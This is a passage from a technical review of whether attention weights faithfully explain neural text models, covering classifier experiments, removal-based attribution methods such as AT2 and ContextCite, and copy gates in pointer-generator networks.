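Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on recurrent networks for two-way classification. The simplest was to train a network with equal attention weights and see whether it did worse than one with learned weights. It did hardly any worse on news articles. Its F1 score, which combines how many positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive labels are right, was 0.960 on AG News, against 0.964 with learned attention. The scores were 0.879 and 0.902 on IMDB, and 0.706 and 0.775 on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that a task can't be used to test whether attention explains anything if equal weights do just as well on it, and they dropped both news datasets.

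This helps attention's defenders less than it may seem. A heat map of the AG News classifier would still look informative, and a reader who had not run the baseline would have no reason to doubt it. A network trained with attention may also rely on it more than the task requires. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that equal weights lowered an IMDB classifier's accuracy by 0.8 points when used from the start of training, but by 6.3 points when they replaced its learned weights afterwards.

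Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same network from different random starting points to see how much its maps vary by chance. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the maps stayed surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, the maps for patients without the diagnosis varied so much that the adversarial maps for the same patients no longer looked unusual.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks as adversaries. Each learned to match the original's predictions on the whole training set while keeping its attention as far from the original's as possible. The results confirmed part of Jain and Wallace's claim. One adversary on IMDB reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and an F1 score of 0.905, no worse than the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this should concern anyone looking for one true explanation in an attention map, but they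 found that different maps usually changed predictions more than the separate search for each text had suggested. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubted that the test is fair, because an adversary that has to repeat the original's mistakes may have to rely on the same patterns in the data, and so end up with similar attention.

The last test moved the weights into a simpler network that processes each word on its own, and kept them fixed while that network trained. If a set of weights marks words that matter in themselves, it should help the simpler network.

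| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network had higher F1 scores with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights produced lower scores than equal weights on SST and IMDB, even though the IMDB adversary was an excellent classifier.

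This is good evidence that ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words, but weaker evidence that the resulting map is faithful. The simple network shows that the highlighted words are useful to some classifier. The original network may still have relied on other words, or on information that its encoder had moved between positions. The IMDB adversary, for example, made accurate predictions using weights that are useless as a guide to which words are informative.

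### Removing words in order of attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the encoder's vectors by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's label changed. Their networks sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible labels.

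Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. Both results favour attention. But in a network that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the label in about 84% to 90% of test cases, although most texts had ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy probably explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to label it, so removing one proves little about whether the network used that sentence.

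To get around redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time until the label flipped. If attention ranks importance well, removing the items with the highest weights first should flip the label quickly. They compared this order with a random order, ranking by the gradient (how steeply the decision changes with each weight), and ranking by the gradient times the weight. The attention order often flipped the label sooner than the random order but later than the gradient order. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the label first in at least 1.6 times as many test cases as the attention order did.

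The encoder mattered here too. Networks that attended to individual words through a recurrent encoder often kept the same label until a very large share of the words had been removed. The label changed much sooner with an encoder that combined each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better.

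### Encoders that mix words

Both groups suspected that recurrent encoders spread information from a few important words across many vectors. Tutek and Šnajder tested this by changing the encoder. They started with the same sum of word scores, α₁ℓ₁ + … + αₙℓₙ, and looked at the individual ℓᵢ. If the encoder has copied the prediction into every word's vector, the ℓᵢ are all nearly equal. For example, if the scores are 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1, every possible set of weights gives a total between 2.9 and 3.1, so changing the attention weights doesn't affect the prediction.

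They found something close to this in ordinary recurrent classifiers. In one SST sentence, most words gave nearly the same probability on their own as the whole sentence did, including neutral words that a reader would call irrelevant. They then trained networks with a penalty on the distance between each word's encoded vector hᵢ and its original vector. On AG News, the average probability that a correct classifier gave its prediction from one word's vector fell from 0.887 to 0.615. (For a two-way choice, 0.5 means no opinion.)

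These networks were far more sensitive to altered attention. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary network's F1 score by 13.4 points and the penalised network's by 43.3. Before shuffling, the penalty lowered the score only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1. Simply attaching the original word vector to the encoded one made almost no difference on IMDB, perhaps because the network could still rely on the mixed part.

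Sensitivity to shuffling doesn't prove that a map is right, and Tutek and Šnajder had no human-marked texts to check the highlighted words against. They described the method as an improvement but not foolproof. Their experiment does show that much of the insensitivity found in 2019 came from the encoder and that training can reduce it. In a preliminary test, deeper encoders made the problem worse. With three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary IMDB network's score by only 1.4 points.

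The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the vectors of ordinary recurrent encoders point in similar directions, and that forcing them apart made attention agree better with a gradient-based measure. Making attention sparse, so that most weights are exactly zero, doesn't help much if each vector it attends to still contains the whole text. According to the same survey, Meister and colleagues found that sparse weights matched other importance measures less well than ordinary ones.

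### What a weight leaves out

Until 2024 both sides of the dispute had relied mostly on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the mathematics for a small transformer classifier with one layer. If it has one attention head, its output is

f = α₁(W·v₁) + … + αₙ(W·vₙ)

where vᵢ is word i's value vector and W is the final layer. The contribution of word i is therefore its weight times W·vᵢ. An attention map shows the weight and leaves out the other factor, which can be zero or negative. A word with a weight of 0.50 contributes nothing if W·vᵢ is 0, while a word with a weight of 0.20 contributes −0.60 if W·vᵢ is −3.

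Lopardo and colleagues then derived what two other explanation methods report for this network. The gradient with respect to word i's input vector has two parts,

αᵢWᵥᵀWᵀ + (αᵢ/√d) × W(vᵢ − v̄) × Wₖᵀq

where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the value and key vectors, q is the query, d is the length of the key vectors and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of all the value vectors. The first part is the effect of changing what the word contributes. The second arises because a change to the word also changes how much attention it gets. Both parts are proportional to αᵢ, which explains why attention and gradients correlate to some extent in so simple a network.

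The other method, LIME, deletes random sets of words from the text and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts with no repeated words, its score for word i is approximately

1.5 × W(αᵢvᵢ − α′ᵢv′ᵢ)

where the primes mark the weight and value vector of the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. LIME therefore takes account of the value vector, the final layer and the direction of the effect. In one review, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while all the other methods disagreed. LIME could also show that "questionable" counted against a positive verdict, which an attention weight can't do because it is never negative.

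These formulas describe where the methods differ but don't establish which is best in a real model. The network has only one layer and lacks the non-linear steps between layers that real transformers have. LIME also has faults, since its deletions can create texts unlike any in the network's training data. Still, the omission also occurs in larger models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that methods combining attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone.

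### From classifiers to a decoder that copies

Jain and Wallace explicitly left out tasks in which a network generates a sequence, and there are good reasons to expect different results on those tasks. Their classifiers scored each word against a fixed learned vector, whereas a decoder scores each cell against a state that changes at every step. Vashishth and colleagues argue that a fixed vector turns attention into little more than a gate that lets some words through and dampens others. Such a gate may let through evidence for both verdicts. In a review that called a film great but regretted that it wasn't available on home video, the words with the most attention were "great", "too" and "bad".

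Altering the weights did far more damage when they also depended on a second text. Shuffling the weights lowered the accuracy of Vashishth and colleagues' recurrent network by 5.1 points on IMDB but by 41.0 on SNLI and 54.8 on CNN questions, and translation quality also fell sharply. The SNLI and CNN figures are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because in these networks the second text reaches the final layer only through the attention weights, so destroying the weights removes that text altogether. SNLI accuracy fell from 75.7% to about 35%, roughly what guessing among three labels would give. A decoder depends less on attention, since its state also feeds the output directly.

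The CNN result also shows a limit of the correlation test. Jain and Wallace found a τ of just 0.20 between attention and gradients on the same task with a similar network. An output can evidently depend heavily on attention even when attention agrees only weakly with gradients.

Suppose a decoder with a copy route has a fixed gate g, and every cell holds a different word that is not in the vocabulary. Moving an amount m of attention from one cell to another then moves exactly g × m of the output probability, which limits how far adversarial weights can differ from the originals. In the earlier "abe forsythe" example, the gate was 0.95 when the model wrote the name. Shifting all 0.90 of the name's weight to "ned kelly" would move 0.855 of the probability and change the output. An adversarial map could stay within the 0.05 tolerance that Jain and Wallace allowed for question answering only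 if it remained close to the original.

At the next step, "acted", the gate was 0.05. Shifting all 0.75 of the weight on "ned kelly" to another cell would move less than 0.04 of the probability through the copy route. Whether the output changed would then depend on the generation route, where the doubts raised by the classifier experiments apply again. So Jain and Wallace's second objection can apply fully to one square of a map and hardly at all to the square beside it.

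On the copy route, encoder mixing can affect whether a cell gets a high weight, because the score depends on the mixed vector, but it can't change which word the weight supports. The missing factors that Lopardo and colleagues identify don't apply here, because the model computes the copy probability from the weight without using a value vector or final layer.

Repeated words are an exception, as in a similar case from the question-answering experiments. In a bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that the adversarial weights in such examples shifted to another occurrence of the correct word. A copy mechanism has the same weakness when "2003" appears in two cells, as in the earlier example.

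A contradictory map is also harder to construct when the input is short. An adversary can adjust 179 weights for a film review, but a row in Bao and colleagues' dataset has only about four cells. If the vectors of those cells are linearly independent, no other set of weights produces the same context vector. The output could still be the same if later layers discard the difference, but the easiest way of constructing a contradictory map is gone. A large vocabulary also makes the task harder, because the adversary has to preserve the probabilities of thousands of words instead of one score.

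The large vocabulary also makes Serrano and Smith's test hard to transfer to text generation. They warned that when a network chooses among so many words, almost anything might change its decision. A decoder that switches from "acted" to "starred" has changed its output without changing its use of the table. One can't use their figures to estimate how often attention is misleading in text generation.

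The general doubt has nevertheless persisted beyond the work on classifiers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when someone tells a language model not to use a particular word. The forbidden word received nearly the same average attention weight when the model avoided it (0.012) as when the model used it (0.011). These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a single head.

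Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of small language models, which increased the attention on these words by 16% to 24%. Predictions in two of the models didn't measurably improve, a third showed signs of harm, and in a fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, and ran some models with just two random seeds. Uniformly increasing attention on words like "of" and "the" is also very different from moving attention away from a name that a model is about to copy.

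## The case that attention is evidence once tested against interventions

The classifier experiments give good reasons not to read a raw attention weight as an explanation, but they don't show that the weights are worthless, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests suggest they aren't. On a third view, a weight is a measurement that still needs calibrating. Researchers change the input, record how much the output changes, and accept as evidence the weights that would have predicted the change.

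The design of a pointer-generator provides part of the calibration, because the copy gate g converts attention weights into output probability. A transformer without a copy mechanism has many heads and no such conversion factor, so researchers have to estimate one by experiment.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse faithful explanations with plausible ones. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning.

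People can't assess an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Human labels have the same problem, because they record which words ought to matter. When Table2Seq wrongly copied "1-1", for example, an annotator would have marked "freedom cup" as the source, so a map that correctly showed attention on "1-1" would have received a lower score.

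A map can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing and so make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model's computation, and some inputs will always expose a mismatch. We therefore learn little from one more counterexample. It would be more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. In a pointer-generator, faithfulness can even change from one decoding step to the next, along with the copy gate.

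### One coefficient per attention head

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) calibrate the attention heads of language models against the effects of removing sources, which are words or sentences of the input. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), scores each source by its influence on a generated sentence. A source influenced the output if removing it makes the same output less likely.

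Let Aₕᵢ be the attention that head h gives to source i, added up over the words in the source and averaged over the words of the generated sentence. With m heads, the score of the source is

scoreᵢ = θ₁A₁ᵢ + … + θₘAₘᵢ

where θₕ is a learned coefficient for head h that stays the same for every input. If all the coefficients are equal, this is ordinary averaging. Suppose there are two heads, and that sentence A receives weights of 0.30 and 0.05 from them while sentence B receives 0.05 and 0.60. Averaging ranks B first, with 0.325 against 0.175. If the first head has a coefficient of 2 and the second 0.1, A comes first with 0.605 against 0.16. A coefficient can also be negative, which suits heads that attend to a word and lower its probability.

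To learn the coefficients, the team collected 2,000 prompts with the model's own responses. They made 32 versions of each prompt, masking each word or word piece of the source text with a probability of one half, and measured how likely the model was to produce a given sentence of its original response. For each version, AT2 adds up the scores of the unmasked words. The team transformed the measured probabilities to spread out values near 0 and 1, then adjusted the coefficients so that AT2's sums correlated with them as closely as possible.

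### Three heads and a football report

One example shows why the heads need separate coefficients. The team gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and added that Rackers had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mapped the attention of three heads for that last sentence. Head 4 in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25" in the report. The report also gives the lengths of several touchdowns, such as 8, 55 and 28 yards. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 put high weights on apparently unrelated passages. All three maps accurately record the model's attention during that sentence, but only the first tracks the numbers in the answer. Averaging over all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.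 AT2 gave high scores to words related to the answer, and so did a method that ran 256 removals on this one example.

Choosing the layer 19 head by eye is itself a judgement of plausibility. The coefficients, which the team learned from removals on a different dataset, are better evidence. The head with the highest coefficient also attended to words that seem relevant to the sentence, and the head with the coefficient closest to zero did not. But these maps average over the whole sentence, so they can't show whether the head attended to "21" at the step that produced "21", which is what a reader of a copy map wants to know.

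### Two scores for an attribution method

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attribution methods by two scores. The top-k drop tests whether a method finds the most important sources. One removes the k sources with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original output Y falls:

top-k drop = log P(Y | full input) − log P(Y | input without the top k sources)

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.06, the drop is log 10, or about 2.3. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more.

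The linear datamodeling score covers all the sources. To compute it, one removes many random sets of sources and, for each set, predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities. Suppose three sources have scores of 3, 1 and 0. Keeping the first two gives a prediction of 4, keeping only the first gives 3, and keeping the last two gives 1. If the measured probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, they are in the same order as the predictions, so the correlation is 1. If the first two probabilities were swapped, it would be 0.5.

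The second score is close to what AT2 is trained to maximise, so AT2 has an advantage over plain averaging. The comparison is still informative because the team tested AT2 on new examples and also trained versions of it on other datasets.

### Averaging, repeated removal and cost

The main alternative to AT2 is *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method by some of the same researchers. For each response, it removes random sets of sentences from the input and fits a separate linear model to the results. That model's coefficients are the sentences' scores. In the paper's tests, averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

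The AT2 experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries (CNN DailyMail) and three question-answering datasets (Hotpot QA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), with 400 examples from each. The team also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, on DROP, which contains the football question, and on a set of opinion questions about global issues. For this model, they scored the parts of the intermediate reasoning as sources.

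On both scores, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient-based method. It performed about as well as fitting a new model to each response using many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging again did poorly. The attention weights on that model therefore contained information about influence, and much of the failure came from averaging useful heads with useless ones.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as running the language model 64,000 times. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, while the rival method needs at least 32 runs for similar quality. Training AT2 is therefore not worthwhile for checking a handful of maps, but it saves compute overall after about 2,000 responses if the rival method uses 32 runs per response, or after about 250 if it uses 256.

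AT2 also helped select passages for question answering. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of them relevant. When the team kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and the model answered again, its answers improved more than when the team chose passages by averaged attention or by 32 removals.

Interventions can also help select heads. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MultAttnAttrib*, use just eight heads to locate the text or images behind an answer. To choose them, they took 90 labelled examples, replaced the evidence for each answer with material of the same size from another document, and ranked the heads by how much less they attended to that position. This consistently worked better than choosing the heads that attended most strongly to the evidence. The replacement reveals when a head attends to a position regardless of its content. It can therefore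 show that a head's attention depends on the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on that head.

### Comparison with random words

A large drop in a response's probability after removing text is hard to interpret on its own, because removing almost any words damages a text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, for instance, reports a large relative change in the log-probability of a response after removing the text that its attention method identifies. To interpret that change, one also needs to know what removing other words would have done.

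Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into the test. They keep the 20% of words with the highest attention, remove the rest, and check how much of the model's original prediction survives:

retention = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

Here s is the model's score for its prediction when given the kept words, an empty text or the full text. In their illustration, a model scores "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. "Gorgeous seductive" alone scores 0.72, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of these random sets that the attention set beats, and chance would give 50%.

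This test measures whether the highlighted words are enough to preserve the output, while the top-k drop measures whether the output gets worse without them. Basu and Chakraborty ran it on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four classification tasks, with 500 examples per task. Because shortened texts look unnatural, they also ran a version that replaced the other words with words from other examples instead of deleting them. Each entry below gives attention's win rate in per cent, first with deletion and then with replacement.

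| Model | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDB (long reviews) | e-SNLI (inference) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
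| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

With deletion, the win rates range from 44.0% to 94.9%. Both extremes come from the same task, IMDB, so we can't call attention faithful or unfaithful even for a single task without naming the model. Prompt wording also matters, since GPT-2's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five versions of the SST-2 instructions.

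Whether attention counts as evidence can depend on the choice of intervention. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beats 86.4% of random sets with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and in five of the 28 pairs in the table, only one of the two results passes that threshold. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the explanation. Qwen's results on e-SNLI are much firmer evidence because they nearly match, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

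Attention did better here than gradients, which the 2019 experiments had used to judge it. With deletion, the words ranked highest by gradient did worse than random words in 14 of 28 cases, while those ranked highest by attention did worse in four. In short reviews, the gradient often ranked an opening "a" above the adjectives. Disagreement with gradients is therefore weak evidence against an attention map unless the gradients have themselves passed a test.

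Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over every layer and head, the procedure that AT2 improves on, so a better choice of heads might raise the win rates. The model in their tasks also chooses a label, so a win rate of 94.9% on film reviews doesn't carry over to an attention map of a model copying names from a table.

### Agreement with human-marked words

In the e-SNLI dataset, people marked the words that were the reasons for each label, so Basu and Chakraborty could compare plausibility with faithfulness directly. For each example, they measured how much the words with the most attention overlapped with the marked words, then correlated that overlap with the win rate. The correlation was 0.016 for GPT-2 and Mistral, and 0.033 for DeepSeek.

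A map that matched human judgement was therefore no more likely to beat random words than one that did not. With 351 to 462 examples per model, the study had only about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could have missed a weak one. The win rate for a single example is also a rough measure, which tends to hide real relationships. But the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, and it means that a sensible-looking map needs the same testing as a strange one.

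### Removal and copying

Even an attention score that perfectly predicts the effects of removing text would not be a record of copying, because text can influence an answer without being copied and can be copied without influencing it. A question, for example, influences its answer even if none of its words appear there. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that removal-based methods may therefore give the question overwhelming credit, even when the informative evidence is in another passage. The ContextCite paper distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and a source that the model misreads can cause a statement without supporting it.

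Conversely, a model can copy a word from a source that has almost no measured influence. Suppose "2003" appears in two cells and either one is enough for the model to write it. The output counts as 1 if at least one cell remains and 0 if neither does. Removing each cell with probability 0.5 gives an average output of 1 when the first cell is present and 0.5 when it is absent. A linear model fitted to these outputs therefore gives each cell a score of 0.5, whereas a single cell containing "2003" would score 1. The scores would be the same whichever cell the model had copied from.

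Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, observed this pattern in long documents that state the same fact more than once. ContextCite gave the annotated passage about a third of the score it gave a passage with no duplicate, while all the duplicates together scored about as much as the single passage. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the team masked the annotated location, but not when they masked every location. Masking every location shows that the answer depended on the fact being in the document, but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, no combination of masks can show which instance the model read.

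The model's memory can also duplicate the information in a passage. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, note that a passage may support an answer and still score near zero because the model could produce the answer without it. The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score can't reveal this problem, since both also rely on removal.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the origin of claims more directly. They replaced a date or other number in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model reported the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, 35 of 426 classifiable claims came from memory. ContextCite's scores separated the two kinds of claim no better than guessing (0.507, where 0.5 is chance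 and 1 is perfect). Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible value at once, whereas a false value puts the passage in conflict with the model's memory. They didn't test AT2, but it learns from the same kind of removal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of AT2 as evidence of copying. Its scores are additive, so they miss interactions between words. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model produces. A model deciding between "21" and "27" may therefore attend to both numbers in the football report, whichever it writes.

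### Transfer between tasks and models

AT2 saves work only if its coefficients remain valid for new inputs. Results within one model are encouraging, since AT2 did about as well after training on a general dataset as after training on the task itself. But for the two models that answered from a supplied text, the general dataset covered summarising, information extraction and question answering, which are close to the test tasks. The reasoning model provides stronger evidence, because its coefficients came from law, logic and maths problems and still worked on opinion questions.

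Other studies also find that useful heads carry over between related tasks. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) reports that the eight best heads in one layer were the same on two datasets of questions that require several facts. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), which covers 50 linguistic phenomena, finds that some heads were useful across language directions but only sometimes across phenomena. Tran and colleagues found that the best heads for locating text differed from those for locating images.

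Each model requires its own coefficients, because a particular head in one model, such as head 4 in layer 19, has no counterpart in another. The largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. None of the AT2 tests involved describing a table, so using AT2's scores to trace copied cells would first require checking them against the effects of removing cells from tables.

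## Whether the word was copied or generated

The published Table2Seq map has a dark square for "ned kelly" at step 2, where the model wrote "acted". Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that the copy gate works, because the model generated "acted" from its vocabulary even though they describe the cell as having a high probability of being copied. But the map doesn't show the gate's value. If the gate was nearly closed at step 2, the model was unlikely to copy the name even though its square is dark.

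Bao and colleagues print no gate values for this sentence, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose "ned kelly" has an attention weight of 0.7, the gate g is 0.2, and the vocabulary softmax gives "acted" a probability of 0.9. The name is outside the vocabulary and "acted" is not in the table, so each has only one route to the output:

P(ned kelly) = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

P(acted) = (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72

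"Acted" is about five times as probable as the name. With the same weights, the name would be more probable only if the gate were above 0.9 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.56. Gates of 0.2 and 0.8 would therefore produce different words from identical columns of the attention map.

### The copy share of a word

"Acted" is an easy case, since a word that isn't in the table can't be a copy. Many words are in both the table and the vocabulary. For these, dividing the copy term by the total probability gives the word's copy share:

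copy share of w = g × A(w) / P(w)

where A(w) is the sum of the attention weights on all cells containing w. The share is 1 for a word outside the vocabulary and 0 for a word that is not in the input.

If "2003" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a vocabulary probability of 0.4, and the gate is 0.5, copying contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the word's probability and generation contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Copying therefore accounts for 60% of the total of 0.50. The table compares this case with others, and all of them are invented.

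| Output word | Weight on its cell | Gate g | P_vocab | P(word) | Copy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acted | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0% |
| 2003 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 27% |
| 2003 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2003 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 93% |
| abe forsythe | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.855 | 100% |

The three rows for "2003" would look the same on an attention map.

The gate alone isn't enough to tell whether a word was copied, either. With a gate of 0.1, an attention weight of 0.9 and a vocabulary probability of 0.001, the copy route supplies 0.09 and the generation route 0.0009, so copying accounts for 99% of the word's probability. The network would output such a word only if the vocabulary softmax had spread its probability thinly over many words, which is plausible when the next word should be a rare name.

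A pointer-generator adds a copying term and a generating term to get each word's probability, and the decoder searches for probable words in the combined distribution. Beyond the sizes of those two terms, there is no fact about whether a particular "2003" was copied or generated. A copy share of 60% is easiest to understand by imagining a different network, one that tosses a weighted coin to choose a route and then draws a word from that route. Of all the times that network wrote "2003" at this step, it would have copied the word 60% of the time. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, acknowledge that mixing the two distributions makes it hard to determine exactly whether a word was copied or generated.

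The copy-paste head of Godey and Artzi can make an explicit choice between copying and generating each word. Its gate is the probability that the ordinary output layer gives to a special copy token. When the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, it can first draw from the vocabulary plus this token, then choose an earlier word to copy only if it draws the token. This produces each word with exactly the probability that the mixture gives it, and records whether the word was copied or generated. If the model always takes the most probable word instead, the probabilities from copying and generating are combined, and only the share that came from copying is available.

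### Why a match with the input does not prove copying

Text often repeats itself, and a language model can predict many of the repetitions without a copy mechanism. In the web text that Godey and Artzi used for training, about 60% of tokens (words or word pieces) had already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so. Yet the average gate of their smallest model was only about 0.09. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because this model read about 2,000 tokens at a time and an average gate is not an average copy share. But counting every repeated token as a copy would still greatly overstate how much the model used its copy route.

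An open gate doesn't show that the model needed to copy. Godey and Artzi trained a model on single bytes, with only 257 possible symbols. Its gate averaged 0.11, but it predicted text no better than a model with no copy mechanism, so it could evidently have done as well by generating from the vocabulary.

Longer matches are better evidence that text came from the input. Zhang and colleagues use match length in CopyGen, an add-on that helps existing language models reproduce passages exactly. At each step, CopyGen measures the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also appears in the source. It allows copying only when the run reaches a minimum length, so that a shared comma or common word doesn't trigger it. A small trained component then makes the final choice. But even a long run doesn't show whether a token was copied or generated. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their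 models, Qwen3-8B, already ranked most of the correctly copied tokens first by a large margin, so it would have generated most of them without the add-on.

Attention can also affect a generated word through the context vector. If "ned kelly" stood under a header such as "role", which Table2Seq includes in the cell's vector, attention to that cell could make "acted" more likely than "won" or "released". In the invented example, the weight of 0.7 gives the name a probability of only 0.14 through the copy route, but it also makes the cell the largest contributor to the context vector. Closing the gate stops the cell from being copied but doesn't remove it from the context vector. The dark square at step 2 may therefore help explain why the model generated "acted", or attention may have moved early to the name that the model copied two steps later. Bao and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

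This kind of influence can make a false statement look supported. Tian and colleagues trained a pointer-generator on Wikipedia biographies and gave it the fact box of Frank Lino, whose article describes him as a crime family member who became an informant. The model called Lino "an American criminal defense attorney". No cell in the box contains "criminal", "defense" or "attorney", so the copy share of those words is zero. Tian and colleagues suspect that the model was following a fluent phrase instead of the source, but they also note a loose connection to "FBI", which is in the box. If an attention map of this sentence had a bright square for "FBI" at "attorney", a reader could easily mistake that connection for a source.

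### Measured gates in news summaries

The best measurements of the gate come from news summaries, for which See and colleagues report the generation probability p_gen, or 1 − g. During training, p_gen started at about 0.30 and levelled off at about 0.53, so by the end the model gave copying a little under half the weight. When the trained model wrote its own summaries, p_gen averaged 0.17, so the copy gate averaged 0.83.

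See and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder's input. In training, the decoder receives the previous word from a human-written summary, while in use it receives the previous word from its own output. Human summaries often depart from the article's wording, so training keeps interrupting any run of copied words. In use, the model can continue copying an article sentence once it has started. A gate value from training can therefore be badly wrong for the sentence shown with an attention map, so researchers need to record the gate while the model generates that sentence.

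In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this for whole test sets. They ran See and colleagues' released model on CNN and Daily Mail articles and saved p_gen and both word distributions at every step. They also trained a model of the same type on XSum, where the summary is the first sentence of a news article and the model sees only the rest.

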